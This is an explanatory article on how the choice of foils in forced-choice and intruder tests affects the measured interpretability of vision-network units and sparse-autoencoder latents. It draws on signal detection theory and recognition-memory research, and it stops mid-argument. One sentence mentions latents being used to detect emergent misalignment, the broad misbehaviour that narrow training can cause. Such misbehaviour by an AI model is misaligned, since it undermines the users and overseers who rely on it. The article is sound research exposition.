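# How the choice of foils changes the measured interpretability of neural features

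## The forced-choice test and its parts

A forced-choice interpretability test measures how well a person, or a machine substituting for one, can predict which inputs activate a small part of a neural network. In the best-known version, a crowd worker sees twenty photographs. The nine on the right strongly activate one part of an image-recognition network, and the nine on the left produce that part's lowest activations. The worker must pick which of the two in the middle also strongly activates the part, then rate their confidence from one to three. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this test on nine networks, had 30 people judge each tested part, and used the share of correct answers as that part's interpretability score.

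The worker never learns what the feature is for and only has to choose which block of photographs fits better. Guessing would be right half the time, so a score of 90% suggests that the worker has learned something from the photographs at the sides. How much is harder to say, because it depends on the foil, the photograph the worker had to reject. Telling a parrot from a lorry takes less understanding than telling a parrot from the same parrot with its feathers covered.

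### Units, features and latents

The early studies used convolutional image networks, which are stacks of layers, each made up of channels. A channel applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, so its output is a grid of numbers, high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the trial with the two blocks, averages that grid into one number per image, called the activation. A unit is anything in the network that yields one such number for each input, such as a single neuron or a whole channel averaged in this way.

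A single unit can respond to more than one concept. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cars and for pictures of cats. One common hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping combinations of neurons. Each concept would then correspond to a direction in a layer's activations. If f(x) is the list of the layer's N activations for an input x, and u is a list of N weights, the activation of the direction u is the weighted sum f(x)·u. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A "feature" is whatever is being tested, either a unit or a learned direction.

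Researchers usually find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network with one hidden layer. They train it to rebuild a layer's activations while only a few of its hidden neurons, called latents, are active at once. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studied autoencoders in which fewer than 60 latents were active at a time, although the larger autoencoders had more than a hundred thousand. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent, from an autoencoder trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, that is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on text about other San Francisco landmarks.

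People have practical reasons to ask whether features like these are understandable. Vision models are now used in clinical decision support and autonomous driving, where a user may need to know what the model is responding to. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) recount in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that researchers have used latents in language models to steer behaviour and to detect emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow training. Someone who amplifies a latent labelled "politeness" is relying on the label to be accurate. Researchers also use interpretability scores to compare autoencoder designs, and these comparisons are reliable only if the scores are.

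### The parts of a trial

The two photographs in the middle of the screen are the queries. The query that activates the feature strongly is the target, and the other is the foil. The eighteen photographs at the sides are reference examples, the only explanation of the feature that the judge (the person or model answering the trial) receives. The nine reference examples with low activation form the contrast panel.

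The foil and the contrast panel are easy to confuse because, in the standard trial, both come from the bottom of the same ranking. The foil is the query participants should reject, while the contrast panel is a set of reference images shown to help them choose, and an experimenter can change either one alone. Borowski and colleagues left the contrast panel out of some trials in one experiment, and people did better when it was there. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the references at the far ends of the ranking but used less extreme queries, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used no contrast panel and took two altered copies of one photograph as queries.

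A report that mentions "minimally activating images" without saying whether they were in the contrast panel, the foil or both therefore leaves out an important detail. When the contrast panel and the foil come from the same source, a judge can match the foil to the panel and pick the target by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) regard this as a fundamental flaw of the design. They replaced the strongly activating references with moderately activating ones that carried almost no information about the feature, and people still did better than chance.

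### How the images for a trial are drawn

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel take their photographs from the ImageNet training set, which has about 1.28 million labelled images, and rank them by the activation of the unit under test. To make t trials, they set aside the top 9t photographs as candidate references and the next t as targets. They divide the candidates into nine bands of t consecutively ranked photographs. Each trial gets one photograph from each band, and no photograph is used twice.

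Each unit has t = 20 trials, so the references come from ranks 1 to 180 and the targets from ranks 181 to 200. One trial might show references from ranks 7, 33, 58 and so on up to 171, with a target from rank 190. The same procedure selects the contrast panel and the foil, starting from the bottom of the ranking.

The bands keep the trials similar. Without them, one trial could receive the nine strongest of the 180 photographs and another the nine weakest. Using several trials per unit also prevents a single odd photograph from determining the score.

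The target always activates the unit a little less than any reference in its trial, so the judge has to extend the pattern slightly and cannot simply look for an even purer case. Both queries also come from the extremes of the distribution. Only one photograph in 6,400 is in the top 200. A high score on such trials therefore measures how interpretable the unit is at those extremes, while most of its responses to ordinary pictures lie in between.

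Small errors in the sampling code can change what the foil is. Borowski and colleagues, who used ImageNet's smaller validation set, planned to divide 200 images from each end of the activation ranking among their participants. They later found, and disclosed in a footnote, that their code had put every tenth image into the same batch instead of every twentieth. As a result, their targets came from ranks 91 to 110 at the top, while their foils came from the 20 least activating images. The error probably had little effect on their result, since both groups are still very extreme, but someone who rebuilt the test from the general description would have used a different pair of queries.

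### Three forms of the task

The trial with two queries is a two-alternative forced choice, a standard design in the psychology of perception. One option is right, so guessing scores 50% on average.

In an intruder task, the judge looks for the one input in a set that does not belong. The task predates the two-query trial and comes from work on topic models, which are statistical models that sort the words of a large document collection into themes. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether these themes meant anything to people. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added an intruder, shuffled the six and asked people to find it. In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, most people find apple at once. If the topic's words have no clear theme, people pick roughly at random and are right about one time in six.

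Chang and colleagues chose intruders that were improbable in the topic under test, so that they were unlikely to belong there, and probable in some other topic, so that people couldn't reject them just for being rare words. The choice of intruder may still have affected the results. Of the three models tested, the correlated topic model predicted held-out text best in most cases but scored worst with human judges. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be because its topics overlap, so an intruder from a closely related topic hardly looks out of place. If so, part of the model's low score was due to harder foils, and its topics may have been better than the score suggests.

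Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the task to latents. Their judge sees five short texts, four that activate the latent and one intruder that does not, and must pick the intruder. Guessing scores 20%. The foil is therefore the right answer, and the activating texts serve as the explanation. The intruder comes from texts that activate other latents. Paulo and Belrose highlight some of its tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, about as many as in the activating texts, so that its formatting doesn't make it stand out. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and the score averages over all ten tenths, so it covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

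The task is also used outside language. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to latents of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, with four genuine windows and one intruder per trial. It counts a latent as interpretable if at least 50% of answers are correct. That threshold is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, but it would equal chance if there were only two.

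In detection scoring, a language model writes a sentence about what a set of activating texts share. A judge, usually another language model, uses only that sentence to predict whether the feature is active on each new text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues score each description on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens.

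The accuracy a judge can reach by guessing depends on the sizes of the two groups of texts, which are not always equal. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes a stored fuzzing run with twenty activating texts and five others. A judge that always answered yes would be right on 80% of them. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers on activating texts with the share on the rest, gives that judge a score of 50%.

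### Kinds of foil

All three forms need an input that activates the feature less than the target does, or not at all. There are four common ways to get one.

| Foil | Where it comes from | What a right answer against it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally activating | The very bottom of the feature's activation ranking | The judge can tell the feature's two extremes apart, by a rough idea of either one |
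| Random | A random draw from inputs that do not activate the feature | The judge knows the general subject or setting in which the feature is active |
| Look-alike | An existing input that resembles the target but does not activate the feature | The judge knows something narrower than what the two inputs have in common |
| Near-miss | A copy of an activating input, altered so that the activation falls | The judge knows which part of the input the activation depends on |

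Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would mostly show birds, so a person could not easily separate feathers from beaks, claws or blue sky. If the foil is a lorry in a garage, a judge who thinks the unit responds to birds chooses correctly, and so does a judge who thinks it responds to blue sky. With a look-alike foil, such as a bat against the same sky, the judge who relies on the sky could not tell which image is right. Only a near-miss, the same bird with its plumage covered, would create that difficulty for the judge who relies on birds.

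Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) built their near-misses in much the same way. They took a strongly activating photograph and placed a 90-by-90-pixel patch at every possible location, making one copy for each. They used the copy with the lowest activation as the foil and the copy with the highest as the target.

The available foils depend partly on the feature. Borowski and colleagues measured their units before the network cut off negative values, so activations could fall well below zero, and the images at the bottom of the ranking could look distinctive. A latent's activation, however, cannot be negative and is exactly zero on nearly every text. Nearly all texts therefore tie for last place in its ranking, and choosing a minimally activating foil amounts to choosing a random one. This is one reason studies of latents tend to start with random foils.

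The way a foil is constructed can also reveal that it is a foil. Chen examined stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects latents and their descriptions, and scored them with a rule that ignores the description. The rule counts the marks on a text and compares the count with the number that the software puts on every non-activating text. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had the description. Chen concluded that the level of such a score is little guide to the quality of the description, but did not find that published rankings of features are wrong.

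An easy foil can produce the same score as a clear feature, so we can't tell from a score of 90% alone how much is due to each.

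## How the foil enters the score

Signal detection theory can describe how much the foil contributes to a score. Psychologists and engineers developed it in the 1950s and 1960s, largely to study how listeners detect faint tones. Its standard references are David Green and John Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) and Neil Macmillan and Douglas Creelman's handbook *Detection Theory* (second edition, 2005). The theory also applies, with little change, to trials with photographs or texts.

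### A trial as a comparison of two noisy numbers

The judge studies the references, forms some idea of what they have in common, and gets an impression of how well each query fits. We call the strength of that impression the evidence for the query. The evidence is noisy, because some targets are poorer examples than others and because a judge will notice a detail on one trial and miss it on the next. The judge picks the query with more evidence. Zawadzka, Higham and Hanczakowski, in *Confidence in forced-choice recognition*, describe the same rule as the usual assumption in models of recognition memory, and point out that the size of the gap in evidence doesn't affect the choice.

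In the simplest version, the evidence for targets follows a normal distribution with mean μ_T, and the evidence for foils follows another with mean μ_F. Both have standard deviation σ, and the two values in a trial are independent. The distance between the means, in standard deviations, is d′ (d-prime):

d′ = (μ_T − μ_F) / σ

The judge is right whenever the target's evidence minus the foil's is positive. That difference has mean μ_T − μ_F. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. Hence

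proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| d′ | Expected score with two options |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 98% |

The formula also works in reverse: a score of 90% implies a d′ of about 1.8.

### Why a feature has no score apart from its foils

The score d′ depends on both the targets and the foils, so only part of it comes from the feature. The mean μ_F describes how well the foils fit the references, and σ depends partly on how much the foils differ from one another. Swapping one set of foils for another therefore changes d′, even when the network, the feature, the references and the judge stay the same.

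Harder foils can lower some features' scores more than others, which can change the ranking of features. A uniform drop would matter less because it would preserve the ranking. Suppose people describe the references for one feature as "dog" and those for another as "floppy ear". An experimenter tests both features against minimally activating foils, and then against photographs of other dogs that do not activate the feature under test.

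| Feature | d′, minimal foils | Score | d′, other dogs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 2.5 | 96% | 0.3 | 58% |
| "Floppy ear" | 1.8 | 90% | 1.4 | 84% |

When the foils are lakes and lorries, the judge of the "dog" feature only has to spot a dog, which usually fills much of the picture. The "floppy ear" feature scores a little lower because an ear is smaller and judges may be less sure that it is what the references share. When every foil is a dog, spotting a dog no longer helps the judge of the "dog" feature. Some dogs leave that feature inactive, so it must respond to something narrower than dogs in general, but the judge has not worked out what. The judge of the "floppy ear" feature can still look for floppy ears.

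Both rankings are valid, but neither score should be called the interpretability of the feature. The 96% is the right score for someone who wants to know whether the "dog" feature will stay inactive on a street with no animals, and the 58% is the right score for someone who wants to know which dogs activate it.

A test that mixes both kinds of foil gives a weighted average of the two scores, so the proportions determine which feature scores higher. In the example, the "dog" feature scores higher only if more than about four in five foils are minimal. Randomly drawn foils are also a mixture of the two kinds, in proportions that depend on the dataset. The "dog" feature will therefore score lower on a dataset with many dogs than on one with few, even if the sampling code is identical.

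### Ceiling effects

Percentages also compress differences near the top of the scale. Raising d′ from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 22 points to the expected score (64% to 86%), while raising it from 2.5 to 3.5 adds only three (96% to 99%). With 100 independent trials per feature, the standard error of a score of 96% is about two points, so a real three-point difference is easy to miss. Lapses of attention also lower the maximum expected score. If judges guess on 4% of trials, even a perfectly clear feature gets an expected score of 98%.

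Rollins, Khuu and Lodi (2019), in *Encoding variability accounts for false recognition of noncorresponding lures*, recorded eye movements during a memory experiment and wanted to compare correct and incorrect trials. When the foils were unrelated, their 43 participants made too few errors for this comparison.

A ceiling can also hide the effect of the foil. Suppose a harder foil lowers the d′ of two features by 1, from 4.5 to 3.5 for one and from 2 to 1 for the other. The clearer feature's score drops from 99.9% to 99.3%, while the other's drops from 92% to 76%. An experimenter reading the percentages would conclude that the foil hardly matters for the clearer feature, even though it lowers d′ equally for both. The remedy is to choose foils that leave most scores in the middle of the range.

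### The two-alternative score and the AUROC

In detection scoring, the judge sees inputs one at a time, and a common summary of its scores is the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly drawn activating input scores higher than a randomly drawn non-activating one, counting ties as half. It equals the expected accuracy on a two-alternative trial, where one input of each kind is drawn at random and the judge picks the one with the higher score, guessing if they tie. Green and Swets give this result, which does not require normal distributions.

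For example, suppose a judge scores three activating texts 4, 6 and 9, and three non-activating texts, the foils, 1, 5 and 6. There are nine possible pairs of an activating text and a foil. The 4 outscores one foil, the 6 outscores two and ties with one, and the 9 outscores all three. Counting the tie as half a win, that makes 6.5 wins out of nine, so the AUROC is 0.72. A judge who used these scores to pick the activating text from random pairs would average 72% correct.

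An AUROC therefore depends on the foils just as much as a forced-choice score does. If a latent has an AUROC of 0.96, that score was measured against a particular collection of non-activating texts. The numbers in the "dog" example would be the same if they were AUROCs.

The equality holds under three conditions. Both tasks must draw their inputs from the same two populations, the experimenter must pair the inputs at random, and the judge's evidence for an input must not depend on the other input in the pair. Matching each foil to its target breaks the second condition, and the effect can be large.

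### More options, and odd ones out

With five options, the target has to beat four foils instead of one. If the foils' evidence has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and φ is the standard normal density, the expected score with m options is

proportion correct = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here x is the target's evidence, φ(x − d′) is the relative frequency of that value, and Φ(x)^(m−1) is the chance that all the foils fall below it. With five options (m = 5), d′ values of 0.5, 1 and 2 give scores of 33%, 49% and 79%. With two options, the same values give 64%, 76% and 92%. A score of 50% therefore means no discrimination with two options, but a d′ of about 1 with five.

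The usual correction for guessing, which subtracts the chance score and divides by the difference between a perfect score and chance, does not make two-option and five-option scores comparable. At a d′ of 1, the corrected score is 52% with two options and 37% with five, even though the judge separates the feature from the foils equally well in both tasks. Comparing the scores requires converting each to d′ with the formula for its own task, and this conversion assumes that the model behind d′ is correct.

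Intruder tasks are also harder because the judge doesn't know in advance what the other items share, or whether the intruder will have more or less of it. In the five-option formula, the judge knows what to look for and picks the query with the most evidence. In an intruder task where the evidence varies along a single dimension, the judge can do no better than pick the item furthest from the rest. This fails whenever two items of the same kind are further apart than one of them is from the intruder.

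With three items, a judge who guesses is right 33% of the time. At a d′ of 1, a judge who knows which kind of item to look for is right 63% of the time, while a judge who knows only that one item is odd is right 42% of the time. The second judge would need a d′ of a little over 2 to reach 63%.

Paulo and Belrose's intruder task for latents includes four activating texts, which give the judge more to go on than a pair would. But the judge must still learn the pattern from the same texts it is judging. A low score can therefore result from the form of the task, so it isn't necessarily worse than a higher score on a two-alternative task.

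### When target and foil share their noise

The analysis so far assumes that the two queries have independent noise, but the noise in similar queries is often correlated. Suppose that half the targets for a feather unit show a bird on a branch, and that the references have led judges to think, wrongly, that branches matter. If every foil copies its target's setting, a branch counts in favour of both queries or neither, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. If half the foils have branches but independently of their targets, the branch sometimes favours the target and sometimes the foil. The foils fit the references equally well on average in both cases, but the task is easier when the settings match.

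Let Δ = μ_T − μ_F, and let ρ be the correlation between the target's evidence and the foil's across trials. The variance of the difference is now 2σ²(1 − ρ), so

proportion correct = Φ(Δ / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

With σ = 1, an unrelated foil at Δ = 1 and ρ = 0 gives a score of 76%. A similar foil at Δ = 0.5 is harder if ρ is still 0, giving a score of 64%, but the score rises as ρ increases.

| Foil | Δ | ρ | Expected score |
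|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | 0 | 76% |
| Similar | 0.5 | 0 | 64% |
| Similar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Similar | 0.5 | 0.75 | 76% |
| Similar | 0.5 | 0.9 | 87% |

A more similar foil therefore does not always make the test harder. Resemblance between the queries reduces their separation, which makes the judge's task harder, but it also cancels noise, which makes the task easier. A foil with half the separation is as easy to judge at ρ = 0.75 as one with the full separation at ρ = 0, and a foil with a quarter of the separation needs a ρ of about 0.94. Two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered by a patch, share almost everything outside the patches, so a test built from them could have a very high ρ.

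Matched pairs also make the forced-choice score differ from the AUROC. In the last row of the table, a judge who saw the same inputs one at a time would have an AUROC of only 0.64, because the inputs are pooled across pairs and the noise shared within each pair no longer cancels.

### Evidence from recognition memory

Psychologists have tested this prediction by asking people to remember pictures. The studied pictures correspond roughly to the references, and the foil is a picture the participant has not seen.

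La Voy's *Effect of Picture Similarity on Recognition Memory* describes Endel Tulving's original 1981 study. Tulving took pictures that ran across two facing magazine pages and had participants study one half of each. In the test, a studied half appeared beside one of three kinds of foil: the other half of the same picture, the unseen half of a different studied picture, or half of a picture that nobody had studied. Participants did best when the foil came from an unstudied picture, next best when it came from the same picture, and worst when it came from a different studied picture.

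The informative comparison is between the two kinds of unseen half. Both resemble something the participant studied, so on average they should seem about equally familiar, but only one kind resembles the target beside it. Steven Clark argued in 1997, as Zawadzka and colleagues recount, that the difference in evidence between target and foil has the same average for both kinds of pair but varies less when the two are alike. In the formula above, this means Δ stays fixed and ρ rises. Wixted and Squire (2010), in *The role of the human hippocampus in familiarity-based and recollection-based recognition memory*, put this in terms of familiarity, saying that a target and its look-alike both feel familiar but the target dependably feels slightly more so.

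La Voy reports that in Tulving's second experiment, with foils that resembled the studied pictures only moderately, the advantage of the target's own look-alike was no longer statistically significant.

Later experiments have reproduced the ordering. Rollins, Khuu and Lodi found the same three steps using photographs of everyday objects, with 25 trials of each kind per participant. Rollins, Khuu and Bennett (2024), in *Event-related potentials during encoding coincide with subsequent forced-choice mnemonic discrimination*, ran 96 trials of each of the two harder kinds with 43 young adults, who again did better against the target's own look-alike (t(42) = 5.66). In the trials used to analyze brain activity, participants averaged 66 right and 17 wrong (80%) against the target's own look-alike, and 62 right and 21 wrong (75%) against another object's look-alike. Those averages leave out people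 with fewer than ten usable errors, so they probably understate the whole group's accuracy.

Hintzman (1988), in *Judgments of Frequency and Recognition Memory in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, applied a simulation called MINERVA 2 to tasks including forced-choice recognition, and researchers have since used it to explain Tulving's result. The model stores a separate, incomplete trace of every studied item. It compares a test item with all the traces at once and adds the similarities into a single number, the global match. Huffman, Rollins and colleagues (2026), in *Supplemental Material*, score the model's answers by the rule used throughout this section. An answer is right if the target's match exceeds the foil's, and a tie counts as a coin toss.

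The simulation suggests that the extra errors come from differences in how completely items are stored. When Huffman and Stark removed this variation from the model, in 2017 work described by Rollins, Khuu and Lodi, its score against other objects' look-alikes rose substantially, and its other scores rose only a little. A foil can be chosen over the target because the foil's original left a better memory trace. The eye movements fit this account. When people wrongly chose another object's look-alike, they had looked at that object more often than at the target while studying. In *Experimentally induced encoding variability influences mnemonic discrimination*, Huffman, Rollins and colleagues (2026) then created the imbalance deliberately by showing the foil's original three times and the target once, and interference increased. The nearest equivalent in an interpretability test would be a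 reference set in which most examples resemble the foil and few resemble the target.

These studies support the claim that shared noise helps when the separation is equal. They do not show the reversal in the last row of the table, where a similar foil is easier than an unrelated one. In the experiments that included unrelated foils, those were the easiest. The reversal is arithmetically possible, but one would have to measure Δ and ρ to know whether it happens in a given test.

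The size of the effect may also depend on how quickly people answer and how often they have studied the items. In *Response time and encoding strength*, Moreland and Clark (2026) found that the advantage of having the target's own look-alike as the foil was strongest in the fastest answers and shrank or reversed in slower ones. The advantage was also larger for items participants had studied three times than for items they had studied once. Judges in an interpretability test have the references in front of them and can take their time, so fast memory judgements may be a poor guide to how much they would benefit.

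Whether the judge sees inputs in pairs or singly can matter too. Migo, Montaldi and colleagues, in *The contribution of familiarity to recognition memory*, discuss a patient, Y.R., whose brain damage had disrupted the recollection of details but spared the sense of familiarity. Y.R. was impaired when answering yes or no to single objects with similar foils, but not when each target was shown beside its own similar foil. This is what we would expect from shared noise if someone relies on familiarity. The evidence is thin, though, and Wixted and Squire point to two group studies, each of five patients with hippocampal damage, in which pairing gave the patients no particular benefit.

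Confidence ratings are a poor guide to how hard the foils were. In Tulving's data, people were more accurate but less confident when the foil was the target's own look-alike than when it was another picture's look-alike. Odyniec, Zawadzka and Hanczakowski note in *Confidence-Accuracy Dissociations in Forced-Choice Recognition* that, in the same data, foils that resembled studied pictures lowered accuracy but left confidence unchanged.

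Zawadzka and colleagues found that confidence in correct answers can rise as accuracy falls. Their 52 students studied nouns in the singular or plural, and each foil was a studied noun in its other form. When students had seen the original noun three times instead of once, their accuracy fell from 63% to 57%, but their average confidence on correct trials rose from 3.63 to 3.87 on a six-point scale. Researchers who collect confidence ratings in interpretability studies, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, can't assume that a confident judge had an easy foil.

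### Where the model may not fit

In a memory experiment, the participant has seen the target before, whereas in an interpretability test the target is a new input and the evidence depends on what the judge thinks the references share. Judges may disagree about what the references share, which makes it less plausible that the evidence follows a single normal distribution.

Suppose judges choosing between two options know the answer for certain on 80% of trials and guess on the rest. They score 90%, the same as judges with a d′ of 1.8 on every trial. With five options, the first group would score 84% and the second 74%. A d′ computed from one score is therefore a convenient description, but using it to predict scores on another task can fail.

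The assumption of equal variances is also doubtful. Targets from the top of a feature's ranking may look much alike, while random foils can vary widely. If the standard deviations differ, the two-alternative formula becomes Φ((μ_T − μ_F)/√(σ_T² + σ_F²)), and there is no longer a single σ to divide by. This is a reason to prefer the AUROC or the plain percentage when comparing features against the same foils, since neither assumes a particular shape for the distributions.

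The assumption that worries me least on paper and most in practice is that judges weigh each query on its own.

La Voy's experiments show how much the choice of foils can lower accuracy. Participants studied pictures and then had to find each one in a line-up of five. When the other four pictures, the foils, were unrelated, participants were right 64% of the time with the pictures side by side and 74% with the pictures one after another. When all five were overlapping sections of one larger picture, with the target at one end of the run, accuracy fell to 13% and 9% respectively, below the 20% expected from guessing.

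The participants had tended to choose the middle sections, which looked most like the rest of the line-up. When La Voy arranged the sections so that the target was the middle one, accuracy rose to 25% and 29%, although the foils still came from the same picture. The expected score could not fall below chance if the evidence for each of the five options were independent and normally distributed, with equal spread and the highest mean for the target. An intruder task encourages participants to compare the options with one another by design, and a two-alternative trial does so whenever one query looks more typical than the other.

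Scores can also fall below chance without any such comparison, because the formula allows d′ to be negative. If the references for a feather unit all show birds, judges will probably look for a bird. If the target is then a feathered hat and the foil is a bird with its plumage covered, most judges will choose the bird, so their d′ will be negative and their score will be below 50%. A score reliably below chance is therefore evidence that judges share a wrong idea of the feature. With an easier foil, they could have scored well despite having the same wrong idea.

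## Minimally activating foils

Borowski and colleagues, who devised the two-query trial, deliberately chose the easiest foils. They wanted to settle a dispute about feature visualizations, which are synthetic images made by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the image strongly activates a chosen unit. Enthusiasts held that these images show what the unit detects. Sceptics replied that the plain method produces something close to noise, and that the rules added to make the images look natural may also make them misleading. Borowski and colleagues were the first to measure whether the images help people predict the activations of units inside a network, as opposed to its final decisions.

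### Why they started with the easiest contrast

Borowski and colleagues took their queries from the two ends of each unit's ranking because they wanted an upper bound on how much an explanation can help. If people cannot pick the target when the foil is about as far from it in activation as the dataset allows, the explanation is unlikely to help with finer distinctions. Success shows only that the explanation helps with the coarsest distinction, so failure is more informative. In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Klein and Brendel later sought an upper bound with a different task, in which participants matched sets of natural images. An upper bound can support a negative conclusion like the one in their title.

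The bound is approximate. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have raised performance further, and a gap in activation is not the same as a visible difference. Each kind of explanation also has its own bound. If one kind beats another with the easiest foils, the order may change with harder ones. Borowski and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to queries with less extreme activations.

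### Two experiments with Inception V1

In Experiment I, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels of Inception V1 (GoogLeNet) in a laboratory. Most earlier work on feature visualizations had used this image-recognition network. Borowski and colleagues drew 36 of the channels at random from across the network and chose the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Every participant judged each channel with natural photographs as references, with synthetic images as references, and with no references. The queries were always natural photographs. Participants had no time limit, and after each trial they learned which photograph was correct.

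Participants chose the target on 92% of trials with natural references, on 82% with synthetic references, and at close to chance with none. They therefore could not reliably identify the target from the two queries alone, as they might have if strongly activating photographs were simply busier or sharper. But the condition without references removed both the maximal and the minimal references, so the 42-point difference between chance (50%) and 92% measures their combined effect.

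Inattention explains little of the remaining error. Borowski and colleagues included trials where one query was a copy of a reference image, and participants missed only two of these 180 trials.

The natural photographs, which the researchers had intended as a baseline, beat the synthetic images they were testing. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster on correct trials with the photographs, and more often very confident. The comparison may favour photographs, since the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs, which is fair but doesn't explain why the synthetic images did worse. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), by Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, offers a possible explanation. For units in the last layer of the same network, synthetic images travel through most of the earlier layers along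 very different paths from natural ones, so a person who studies synthetic images may be studying a different route to the same high activation.

In Experiment II, Borowski and colleagues tested 23 participants (ten experts and thirteen lay people) on 80 randomly chosen channels. The two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). The researchers mainly varied the reference set, which contained either one or nine maximally activating images, with or without an equal number of minimally activating ones. They made this comparison because some participants in the first experiment had said that the contrast panel helped them rule out the foil.

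The table gives the reported scores from both experiments and the d′ calculated from each using the two-option formula. The d′ values are rough because each score is an average over people and channels.

| Experiment and reference set | Natural references | Synthetic references |
|---|---|---|
| I, nine of each kind | 92% (d′ 2.0) | 82% (d′ 1.3) |
| II, nine of each kind | 91% (d′ 1.9) | 72% (d′ 0.8) |
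| II, one maximal image | 73% (d′ 0.9) | 64% (d′ 0.5) |

Going from one reference image to eighteen added 18 percentage points with photographs but only 8 with synthetic images. The gains in d′ also differ, at about 1.0 and 0.3, so the difference is not an artefact of the percentage scale.

Those two reference sets differ in both the number of maximal images and the presence of a panel. The intermediate sets, nine maximal images alone and one image of each kind, would separate the effects. Borowski and colleagues plot the scores for these sets but don't give percentages. They report that performance improved with more information of either sort, and that it improved more for photographs. Nine maximal photographs alone therefore did better than one, so adding the panel to them must have contributed less than the full 18 points. The exact contribution can be calculated from their published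 data.

The contribution of the minimally activating photographs matters because it depends on the foil. They would be a poorer guide against a look-alike or a foil from the middle of the ranking, and a score obtained with them would be a weaker basis for prediction.

The synthetic score also fell from 82% to 72% between the experiments, although both used the same kind of reference set and the same rule for choosing foils. The natural score hardly changed. Borowski and colleagues treat the second experiment as a replication. It did reproduce the ordering of the two scores, but the ten-point drop is as large as the gap between them in Experiment I. The second experiment tested different channels, from five layers instead of nine, and included lay people. Lay people did about as well as experts, so the change of channels is the more likely cause of the drop. An explanation method's score therefore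 depends partly on the units used to test it.

Photographs have consistently helped people more than synthetic images when the foils are minimally activating. Zimmermann and colleagues reproduced this result in 2021 with online crowd workers and a subset of the original channels. When they used near-miss foils in the same paper, photographs and synthetic images helped people about equally.

### Nine networks and one score

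In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues used the test to study whether the growth of vision models had made their units easier to understand. They had two reasons to think it might have. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people also use. A larger network also has more units, so it might not need to pack several concepts into a single unit.

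The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's about one million, and one was trained to resist small input changes designed to mislead it. The rest varied in width, depth or architecture. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it, so that later layers, which have more units, would not dominate the sample. The whole study, including some harder trials, covered 767 units and included 133,310 responses from crowd workers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

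Every network scored about 80% with natural references. Most differences between pairs of networks were not statistically significant, and accuracy at classifying images, which ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, did not predict the score. Scores were lower with synthetic references for every network tested with them. The researchers left out the vision transformers, a newer type of network, because they had no sound way of making synthetic images for them. The hardened network did better with synthetic references than all the others except GoogLeNet, and networks that classified more accurately tended to score lower.

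Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that neither larger models nor larger datasets make individual units more interpretable, and that anyone who wants interpretable units will have to design for them. They also suggest, on weaker evidence, that the newest architectures may have become less interpretable than older ones. In their pilot study, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the average of 84 units has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two networks' averages has a standard error of about 2.3. A gap of three or four points could easily be due to chance, even before correcting for the 36 possible pairs of networks.

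The study could detect a difference of ten points, the smallest its authors had decided in advance to call practically relevant. It found no significant differences, but this does not show that the networks are equal.

### Could the easy foil have hidden a difference?

An average score of 80% can hide ceiling effects, because some units may already score near 100%. Suppose two networks have equally obscure units in one half, while the units in the other half are clear in the first network and much clearer in the second. If the first network's clear units already score near 100%, the two networks could get almost the same average even though the second is more interpretable.

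| | Clear half | Obscure half | Network's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | d′ 3.0, 98% | d′ 0.5, 64% | 81% |
| Second network | d′ 4.5, 99.9% | d′ 0.5, 64% | 82% |

The second network is far better on half its units, and the test credits it with one extra point.

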